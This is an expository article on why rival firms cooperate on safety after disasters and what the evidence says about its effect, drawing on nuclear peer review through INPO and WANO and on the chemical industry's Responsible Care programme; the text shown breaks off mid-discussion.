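# When rival firms cooperate on safety, and whether it changes outcomes

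## Why rival firms cooperate on safety after a disaster

In industry self-regulation, firms in one industry set and police rules for themselves, usually through a joint body that they fund, such as a trade association, institute or standards authority. These bodies write codes of practice, collect accident reports and inspect plants. An inspection by other member firms or the joint body is called a peer review, and one by an organisation independent of the firm and its rivals is called a third-party audit. Some joint bodies also have legal backing, meaning that a regulator or court can act where they cannot, or that there is a credible threat of legislation.

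Rival firms often begin to cooperate on safety after a disaster, as nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, clothing brands and airlines have done. Frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) now make safety agreements with one another too. The reasons firms cooperate are better understood than the effect on safety, which is disputed.

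### One firm's accident, every firm's loss

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The public also came to think worse of other chemical companies, which were not involved in the leak. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. When outsiders cannot tell an industry's firms apart, the firms have a shared reputation, meaning they all gain or lose public trust together.

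Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much a chemical accident at one firm lowered its rivals' share prices. They studied 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they compared share prices in the five days after a rival's accident with the prices they would otherwise have expected. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the value of other firms in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the launch of the industry's joint safety programme in 1989, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Barnett and King do not insist that these modest losses drove companies to cooperate, and think it more likely that firms feared what a larger accident would do.

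Stricter rules spread the damage too, because governments tend to regulate industries rather than single firms. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the Superfund clean-up. Sometimes a firm even loses more than the rival at fault. Barnett and King cite earlier work on car recalls, in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American operators' joint body, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

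### Why a common interest is not enough

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that firms in this position may well fail to look after their common reputation. Olson (2008) restates the argument in *collective action*. If a benefit reaches every member of a group, including those who contributed nothing, each member has a reason to leave the contributing to others. A company free rides when it benefits from others' safety efforts without making its own, for example by putting off replacing its valves and waiting for its rivals' good record to restore public trust.

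Olson thought a group could overcome free riding if it was small or if it used what he called selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of what its own effort brings the group, and in a group of a million, a millionth. David Hume made the same point about group size in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reprints. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse. A very large firm may also have so much at stake that it contributes regardless of what the others do, and King and Lenox think Du Pont was in that position in chemicals.

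The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that economists came to call Olson's argument the "zero contribution thesis". Her own studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers found many communities that protected a shared resource, provided that users could negotiate rules, monitor one another and enforce their agreements. Monitoring is the hard part in industry, because a chemical company cannot see the state of a competitor's pipes as easily as a fisherman can see a neighbour's boat.

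That difficulty persists after firms have joined a scheme, and it takes two forms. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join because membership hides their record. For example, the company with the worst history of leaks might sign up first so that it can display the scheme's logo. Moral hazard occurs when members make less effort after joining because nobody can observe or punish the lapse. For example, a company might sign the code and then cancel its safety training.

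### Ten firms and a fine

Suppose ten identical firms each face a 10% chance of an accident every year. A firm can cut its own risk to 5% by spending 6 a year. An accident costs the firm that has it 100, and costs each of the nine rivals 20 in lost trust and stricter rules.

A firm acting alone won't invest, because it would pay 6 to reduce its expected loss by only 5 (5% of 100). But the investment would also save each of its nine rivals 1 (5% of 20), so the industry as a whole would gain 14 from the 6 spent. If all ten firms invest, each pays 6, gains 5 from its own precautions and 9 from its rivals', and ends up 8 better off.

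| Expected yearly cost to one firm | Own accidents | Rivals' accidents | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests | 10 | 18 | 0 | 28 |
| It invests, the others do not | 5 | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| All ten invest | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| The others invest, it does not | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |

A firm saves 1 by not investing, whatever the others do, but if no firm invests, each pays 28 instead of 20. Game theorists call this a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Nine firms could threaten to stop investing if the tenth shirks, but the threat is not very believable because carrying it out would raise their own costs from 21 to 28.

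A sanction aimed at the firm that shirks works better. A sanction is any penalty for poor performance, from the embarrassment of a chief executive who has to explain a failed inspection to nine competitors, to expulsion, higher insurance premiums or lost business. Since shirking saves only 1, an expected penalty above 1 is enough to make each firm invest. If inspectors catch shirking one time in four, the fine must exceed 4. No firm is fined when they all invest, so the main expense is inspection. Each firm could spend up to 8 a year on it before the agreement stopped being worthwhile.

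In practice a member may leave the scheme rather than pay, so there has to be a penalty for leaving too. Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together, also restricts the penalties that firms can impose on one another. King and Lenox describe a school of thought which holds that shame, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can replace formal penalties. In the example, a firm will invest for its own sake if a rival's engineers show it how to get the same protection for 4 instead of 6.

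Firms do not always need a joint body to invest in safety. In *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, Baniak and Grajzl (2012) study a general model in which identical firms decide whether to pay for precautions and every accident harms the whole industry's reputation. When that harm is small relative to the net cost of precautions (their cost minus the legal damages they avert), no firm invests. When it is very large, all firms invest without any agreement. In between, if each further accident does more harm than the last, some firms may invest while others free-ride.

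The ten-firm calculation leaves out harm to the public. Suppose an accident also does 500 of damage to neighbours who are never compensated. Halving the risk is then worth another 25 a year to them, but no firm counts this benefit. Firms can also gain without preventing any accidents. When nobody invests, each firm loses 18 a year through its rivals' accidents. A joint body that completely reassured the public with plant tours and advertising would save each member that 18, less its share of the campaign's cost, whereas real safety is worth only 8 to each member. Something like this may have happened in the chemical industry. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King calls the industry's programme a success "from a financial perspective", although his other research had found no improvement in members' performance.

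### How to tell whether a scheme worked

A joint body's purpose is therefore poor evidence of its effect. Accident records are the obvious alternative, but they are easy to misread.

One reason is that accidents are rare. The ten firms should expect five accidents in five years if none of them invests, and two or three if all do. But an industry that changed nothing would have three or fewer by luck alone in about a quarter of five-year periods. Detecting a change takes a very large sample even for ordinary injuries, which are far more common. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises a study of 13,251 hazardous American workplaces, in which a lottery decided where federal inspectors would go. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, but the researchers could not quite rule out chance.

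Timing also makes these schemes hard to evaluate, because firms set them up after terrible years, which are usually followed by more ordinary ones. If the ten firms launch a scheme after a year with three accidents, they should expect to return to their average of one the next year even if they change nothing. Performance may also have been improving already. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that pollution from the American chemical plants in their sample fell by 4% a year between 1988 and 2001, for members and non-members of the industry's programme combined. Governments respond to the same disasters too. American plants had to begin reporting their toxic releases in 1987, three years after Bhopal and two years before the industry's programme began, so either the reporting rule or the programme could explain a later improvement.

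Comparing members with non-members helps separate a scheme's effect from general trends and new laws, which affect both groups. But firms choose whether to join, so the comparison can hide a real benefit if the worst firms join to deflect criticism, or suggest a benefit that doesn't exist if the best firms join to advertise their safety.

After a disaster, before-and-after figures for members alone are the weakest evidence, because the disaster is their starting point. A plain comparison of members with non-members is a little better, although *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, a version of a five-point ranking from the British research centre What Works Growth, puts both at level 1 when researchers make no statistical adjustment for other differences.

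What Works Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016) ranks matched and instrumented comparisons higher, at levels 3 and 4. In matching, researchers compare members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics. An instrument is an outside influence that leads some firms to join the scheme but affects accidents only through membership. Researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from the characteristics of the firms that choose to join.

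The choice between matching and using an instrument can change the answer a great deal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, tried both on a database of 2,963 American chemical plants. They estimated by matching that membership of the industry's programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Their estimate rose to 2.99 when they used an instrument, the pressure that pollution regulation put on the parent firm. Matching corrects only for recorded differences, so it understates the benefit if accident-prone firms joined for reasons missing from the data. The higher figure holds only under the strong assumption that pollution regulation did not itself make plants more careful about accidents.

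Randomised trials are the strongest evidence, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not. Inspection cut injury rates by 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%. However, the inspectors worked for the government, so the study did not test whether rivals can inspect each other effectively. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, studied something closer to cooperation between rivals, working with 29 clothing buyers that had committed to enforce a Bangladeshi law on workplace safety committees. According to the 2020 version of the study, 41 of 84 factories were randomly chosen to receive the enforcement. Compliance and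 safety improved overall, but not in the badly managed factories. This study tested only one activity of a joint body. Researchers cannot randomly choose which industries found such a body after a disaster, so the evidence on whether these bodies work comes mostly from weaker comparisons.

Observers hold five different views on whether safety cooperation between rivals works. Some believe that peers can police one another, as American nuclear operators try to do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Others think voluntary codes protect poor performers, and usually cite Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. A third group thinks only enforceable contracts work, such as the Bangladesh Accord between clothing brands and unions. Admirers of the airlines' data-sharing system say that sharing data is enough, provided nobody punishes the people who report. The most sceptical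 observers think joint bodies mainly protect their members, and the carmakers are their best example.

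## Peers policing one another: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) makes the fullest case that rivals can discipline one another. It is a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based on more than a hundred interviews, and it calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation". In Rees's account, American nuclear utilities came to think of themselves as one community with a common standard of conduct, and their chief executives cared enough about one another's opinion to spend money on meeting that standard.

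### Why every operator joined

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a combination of human error, equipment failure and poor design. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Until then each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees put it (quoted in the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*). According to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and none has since left.

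Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to worry about their shared reputation, because a government can close every reactor in the country after one bad accident and get electricity from other sources. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services and Nuclear Power Industries*, contrast this with banking, which governments consider too important to abandon. Three Mile Island had already hurt the industry. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 plants cancelled after the accident and 32 years without a new licence, although slower growth in electricity demand also contributed to the cancellations.

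The utilities were also rivals only in a loose sense. Most sold power in their own territories at regulated prices, so one company could help another run its reactors better without losing customers. Those prices also limited what a company could earn by taking risks.

### From the inspection to the insurance premium

INPO inspects each plant about once every two years. The Oil Spill Commission, which studied the method as a possible model for offshore drilling, puts the usual team at about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest are nuclear staff from other utilities who leave their own plants for that one inspection. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says the host utility supplies some evaluators too.

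The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. On site, the inspectors examine operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection. They watch control-room crews respond to simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe a real start-up or shutdown. They compare what they find with performance objectives that INPO and the utilities wrote together, which are often stricter than federal rules. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

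Such inspections need people who know as much as the staff they inspect. INPO can hire them because it matches industry salaries, which government agencies struggle to do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid mainly according to how many reactors they owned.

After the inspection, INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The ratings grew out of indicators that INPO gave to chief executives at their 1983 workshop. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The share of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed about the same over the years, but INPO has raised its standards in that time, so the ratings do not show whether the industry as a whole has become safer.

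INPO delivers the rating and findings to the utility's chief executive in person, often with impressions it leaves out of the written report. It used to circulate its reports throughout the industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might lead to. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, told the Oil Spill Commission that discussions became more candid as a result. Other plants still receive the useful lessons, with the site's name removed.

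Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's rating. One of them told Rees that the list "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment". An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the problem at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear chief likened this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

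The utility must respond to the findings with a written plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. Plants with low ratings receive extra visits and may borrow experienced staff from other companies. If a company refuses to cooperate, INPO's head approaches its chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. INPO can also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

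Poor ratings also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and losses from interrupted power. Its staff read the ratings at INPO's offices and charge the best sites lower premiums. The insurer also requires policyholders to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, which no company has ever tried to do. The Oil Spill Commission expected that if a company left INPO, the insurer's board would soon discuss whether to end its cover. Voluntary schemes usually lack such a penalty for leaving.

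### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of these methods took place at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. They told the company's top two executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers feared head office would overrule them if they tried. The inspectors returned a year later, ahead of schedule. Pate then wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated the plant 5. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the number of shortfalls at 431.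 It also quotes Pate's warning that poor radiation controls might spread contamination beyond the site.

At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that Pate sent a special letter about it. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods, he met the two executives privately. INPO sent a small team to check on progress and raised the rating to 4 after another inspection in October. Peach Bottom had kept running throughout, although the Oil Spill Commission describes a rating of 5 as triggering a shutdown.

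The regulator, the NRC, was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and in November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern.

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without success, and then told the NRC. According to *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut the one reactor still running within 36 hours. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, confirms that the NRC checked this information before acting on it.

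The shutdown resulted from a tip that contractors inside the plant gave the NRC. The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting it, but the letters and notices from the time do not support this. INPO had criticised the operators' conduct for years, but it learned only in May 1987 that almost all of them were alleged to have slept or been inattentive on duty.

INPO had more influence once the plant had closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented the results, the chief executive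 asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

In December INPO asked to see the interviews from the company's internal investigation, and the company at first refused. The interviews described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. They also described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands, and a shift laughing as it threw a quality inspector out of the room.

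In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had been held accountable for the failure. He sent copies for every director and asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Taylor and Wolak report that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

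The NRC imposed a further fine of $1.25 million, its largest up to that time (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). The commissioners then voted to let the plant reopen, after their staff told them the company had dealt with the "root causes" of the problem (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The reactors restarted in May and December 1989 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

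INPO understood the problem well. It pointed to a lack of corporate support as early as 1984, and NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed both corporate and plant management. But for 27 months before the shutdown, neither INPO's warnings nor its rating of 5 made the executives fix the plant. The insurance link didn't either, although the insurer had arranged in November 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company. INPO's criticism did help to remove executives who had survived the regulator's first fine, but only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company was losing its output.

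Defenders of INPO reply that Peach Bottom made later confrontations easier because other utilities had seen what could happen. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Ellis also testified in 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. If so, INPO sometimes succeeded where it had failed at Peach Bottom, though the regulator's power to close a plant may also have helped persuade those companies.

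### How much safer the plants became

American reactors improved greatly after INPO was founded. The table gives INPO's own figures for the whole industry and a separate set for 47 older plants.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible (capacity factor) | 63% at a typical plant, early 1980s | Median above 91%, 2007 | INPO |
| Automatic shutdowns per plant per year | 6, early 1980s | 0 at most plants, 2007 | INPO |
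| Workers' collective radiation dose | 1980s level | One-seventh of that level, 2007 | INPO |
| Unplanned outages per year of running time, 47 plants | About 10, 1976–79 | About 4, 1986–91 | Calculated from David and colleagues |

Ellis gave slightly different figures in 2010, with seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in radiation dose. Unplanned outages are a better guide to safety than the capacity factor, which mainly measures how productive a plant is. Most unplanned outages begin with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram at high power puts great strain on the equipment, so a second fault may follow the one that caused the scram.

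Serious accidents are too rare to show whether INPO made nuclear plants safer. The United States had none on the scale of Three Mile Island between 1979 and 2012, a period of roughly 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Wallace counts 400 reactor-years before the accident. If the risk never changed and exactly one accident occurred in those 3,400 reactor-years, the chance that it fell in the first 400 was about one in eight. Even this figure overstates the evidence for INPO, because the utilities would not have founded it without the accident.

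David and colleagues followed 5,349 periods of operation at the 47 plants to estimate the chance that a running reactor would have to stop unexpectedly. They allowed for the time since the reactor's last refuelling and the length of its previous outage. Most of the improvement came after 1985 and at the plants with the worst records before Three Mile Island. Most of the other plants did not improve significantly.

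The worst plants could have moved closer to the average because INPO concentrated on them and embarrassed their owners. Pressure from the regulator could also explain the change, since in the late 1980s the NRC kept several of the worst plants shut for years. Some of the worst plants had probably just been unlucky in the late 1970s and would have moved closer to the average anyway. Because every American operator belonged to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they have done for the chemical industry.

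David and colleagues give the lead role to the NRC, which required better control rooms and more training after the accident and inspected plants more often. INPO also pushed for training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators grew from 12 to 71 between 1979 and 1988, but nobody can say how many the utilities would have bought without INPO's pressure.

INPO's separate contribution is clearest in its oversight of management. The NRC commissioned research on management quality in 1982 but could not devise the measurable standards it wanted. The utilities also resisted government inspection of how they managed their plants. In the mid-1980s the NRC left the subject largely to INPO, as Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts. INPO was therefore doing something the regulator was not, though partly because its own members had kept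 the regulator out.

Experience explains some of the improvement too. Reactors had been getting more reliable since they opened, and the average capacity factor was already rising in the 1970s. But Taylor and Wolak point out that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, which experience alone would not explain. The industry also consolidated, from 45 companies operating reactors in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which put many plants under the control of specialists.

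Another explanation is profit. From the late 1990s utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which had to earn their money in a competitive market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors utilities sold and those they kept, and found that safety improved after a sale, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Her summary for LSE (2014) reports fewer sudden malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

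Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research, and found much smaller and less significant effects. Taylor and Wolak also see a danger in the profit motive. During a 2011 shortage in Texas, the wholesale price of power reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. An owner might hesitate to stop a reactor for a safety check at such prices.

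Both groups of reactors in Hausman's study belonged to INPO throughout, so the result does not count against INPO. If the result holds up, it suggests that a stronger financial motive led to some improvements that peer pressure had not. The profit motive cannot explain the earlier gains, because unplanned outages had already fallen sharply by 1991, years before the sales began. Those gains came mostly from the NRC, INPO and growing experience, but the available studies cannot separate their effects.

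### Secrecy and the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

INPO's ratings have never been public, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with low ratings later have more trouble. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an organisation funded by the utilities can judge them impartially.

INPO's defenders answer that inspectors stop writing frankly when many people will read the report, as happened in the early years. They add that the regulator can still learn what the public cannot. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their reports on site, and the two organisations meet four times a year. INPO must also make sure that the NRC learns of any defect it finds that federal rules require a company to report. This is a good answer to the fear that INPO hides dangerous plants from the government,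 but it does not help neighbours or investors who want to know which plants are rated 4.

A more damaging criticism is that INPO can miss problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The hole had been growing for at least four years, and INPO was inspecting American plants about every two years during that time.

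The industry knew that boric acid could cause this kind of damage. INPO's 2007 report mentions boric acid leaks since the early 1980s, some of which had corroded important parts. INPO had been sending specialist teams to examine steam generators since 1996 and the vessels of another type of reactor since 2001. It began specialist visits on boric acid corrosion in 2003, a year after the discovery at Davis-Besse.

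Defenders reply that the regulator missed the hole too. The NRC had considered ordering Davis-Besse to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let the plant run until February 2002. Defenders also point to INPO's response. In 2002 it sent every American plant a report on the failure with recommendations, and its teams later checked that each plant had acted on them. In 2005 it based its inspection standards on a set of safety culture principles. INPO says that plants now tend to find such damage before anything leaks.

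Peer review seems good at spreading lessons that somebody has already learned. It is less reliable at finding problems that a plant's managers have explained away, perhaps because reviewers from similar plants are used to the same explanations.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, nuclear operators worldwide saw, as American operators had after Three Mile Island, that an accident at one plant could hurt them all. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also arranges peer reviews and shares reports of accidents and near misses. An accident in one country can affect operators in others. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, for example, several European countries decided to give up nuclear power.

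WANO had less leverage over its members than INPO. Its members answered to dozens of governments, and some were owned by the state that regulated them. No single regulator could close a plant that ignored WANO's advice, and no single insurer could require membership as a condition of cover. Before 2011, WANO also reviewed plants less often than INPO did. In the United States, a WANO team replaced the usual INPO inspection about once every six years.

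The Fukushima accident exposed a gap in WANO's reviews, which examined how well staff ran a plant but did not normally check whether it was designed to withstand a large enough tsunami. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, belonged to WANO. In 2008 the company's own engineers had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences.

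WANO's supporters say that its reviewers did not fail at Fukushima, because the danger was outside the scope of their reviews. But WANO's members had chosen that scope themselves, and had left out a question that could be very expensive to answer. They have since widened the scope to include preparation for severe accidents, and agreed to hold reviews every four years.

INPO's admirers also reply that WANO was a weaker copy, without the insurer or the strong regulator. The Japanese regulator did not make up for WANO's weakness. In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. Admirers who defend INPO this way concede that embarrassment among peers was never enough by itself, which is consistent with what happened at Peach Bottom.

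## Voluntary codes that shelter poor performers: the chemical industry after Bhopal

King and Lenox treat Responsible Care, the programme that American chemical companies set up after Bhopal, as a leading example of self-regulation without sanctions. The programme had no inspectors like INPO's, no insurer that demanded membership and no regulator ready to close a plant on its advice.

Critics expect such a scheme to suffer from adverse selection and moral hazard, because signing protects a company as well as improving its image. Campaigners who might have singled out a careless company now see it as a member in good standing, and after an accident its lawyers can tell a court that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and say it works only while outsiders cannot measure what each member does.

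### What members promised in the 1990s

Responsible Care was a programme of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council. A handful of sulphuric acid producers founded the association in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. The members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and from then on a company had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output by volume.

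Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products by customers. They specified which procedures companies should have, but each company decided what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount or date. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

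Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them". Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing. It had recently begun to contact slow members and offer help, which one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

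Like INPO, the association thought embarrassment was its most effective tool, and it held thousands of meetings a year at which members could exchange information. But chemical executives could compare only one another's self-assessments, not inspectors' ratings, so a company that exaggerated its progress faced little risk of embarrassment.

Critics noticed these weaknesses early. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated, but found that collective action problems weakened it and recommended a different approach to regulating the industry. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make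 public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review, which covered a member's management procedures but not its emissions or legal compliance. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. Many members were ignoring a rule that anyone could check by telephone, which makes it harder to trust that they followed the rules nobody could check. The tests did not measure how safe the plants were.

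### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested the critics' argument using the toxic-release reports that American plants have had to file since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were larger than average and owned about a third of the plants.

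A ton of one chemical can do far more harm than a ton of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on federal rules that set how large an accidental spill of each chemical must be before a company has to report it. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

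They also had to allow for the size of each plant and for what it made. For each line of business in each year, they estimated the releases to expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

expected releases = a + b × employees + c × employees²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected releases, measured in standard deviations. A plant that released more than others of its size in the same business counted as dirty, even if its total was small. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

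Companies joined more often if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. Such companies had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to be in dirtier lines of business, and to be dirtier than other companies in the same line.

This looks like adverse selection, but the 1990 figures are weak evidence of it because most members that year had presumably joined the association before the programme existed, so the programme cannot have attracted them. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though the link was weaker. Companies that left were dirtier than non-members too, so there is no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

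Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year when King and Lenox compared companies, and 0.021 when they compared plants. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Another possible reason for dirty companies to join was to learn from cleaner ones, but then they should have improved faster than non-members.

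King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. They are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

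The scores measure only a company's performance relative to the rest of its industry, which was improving quickly. Total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate at which companies cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members. When King and Lenox compared plants instead of companies, the increases were 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

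One possible reason, which King and Lenox mention, is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, it helped the public in a way its founders had not intended. Another possibility is that members measured their releases more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. The calculations leave most of the variation between companies unexplained, partly because pollution tends to fall in jumps, when a plant installs new equipment, rather than steadily.

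### Pollution, after allowing for who chose to join

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this evidence left the question open. King and Lenox had estimated plants' earlier sizes partly from a production ratio that the plants reported themselves, and a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. More seriously, the companies that chose to join may have been those that found pollution unusually hard to cut.

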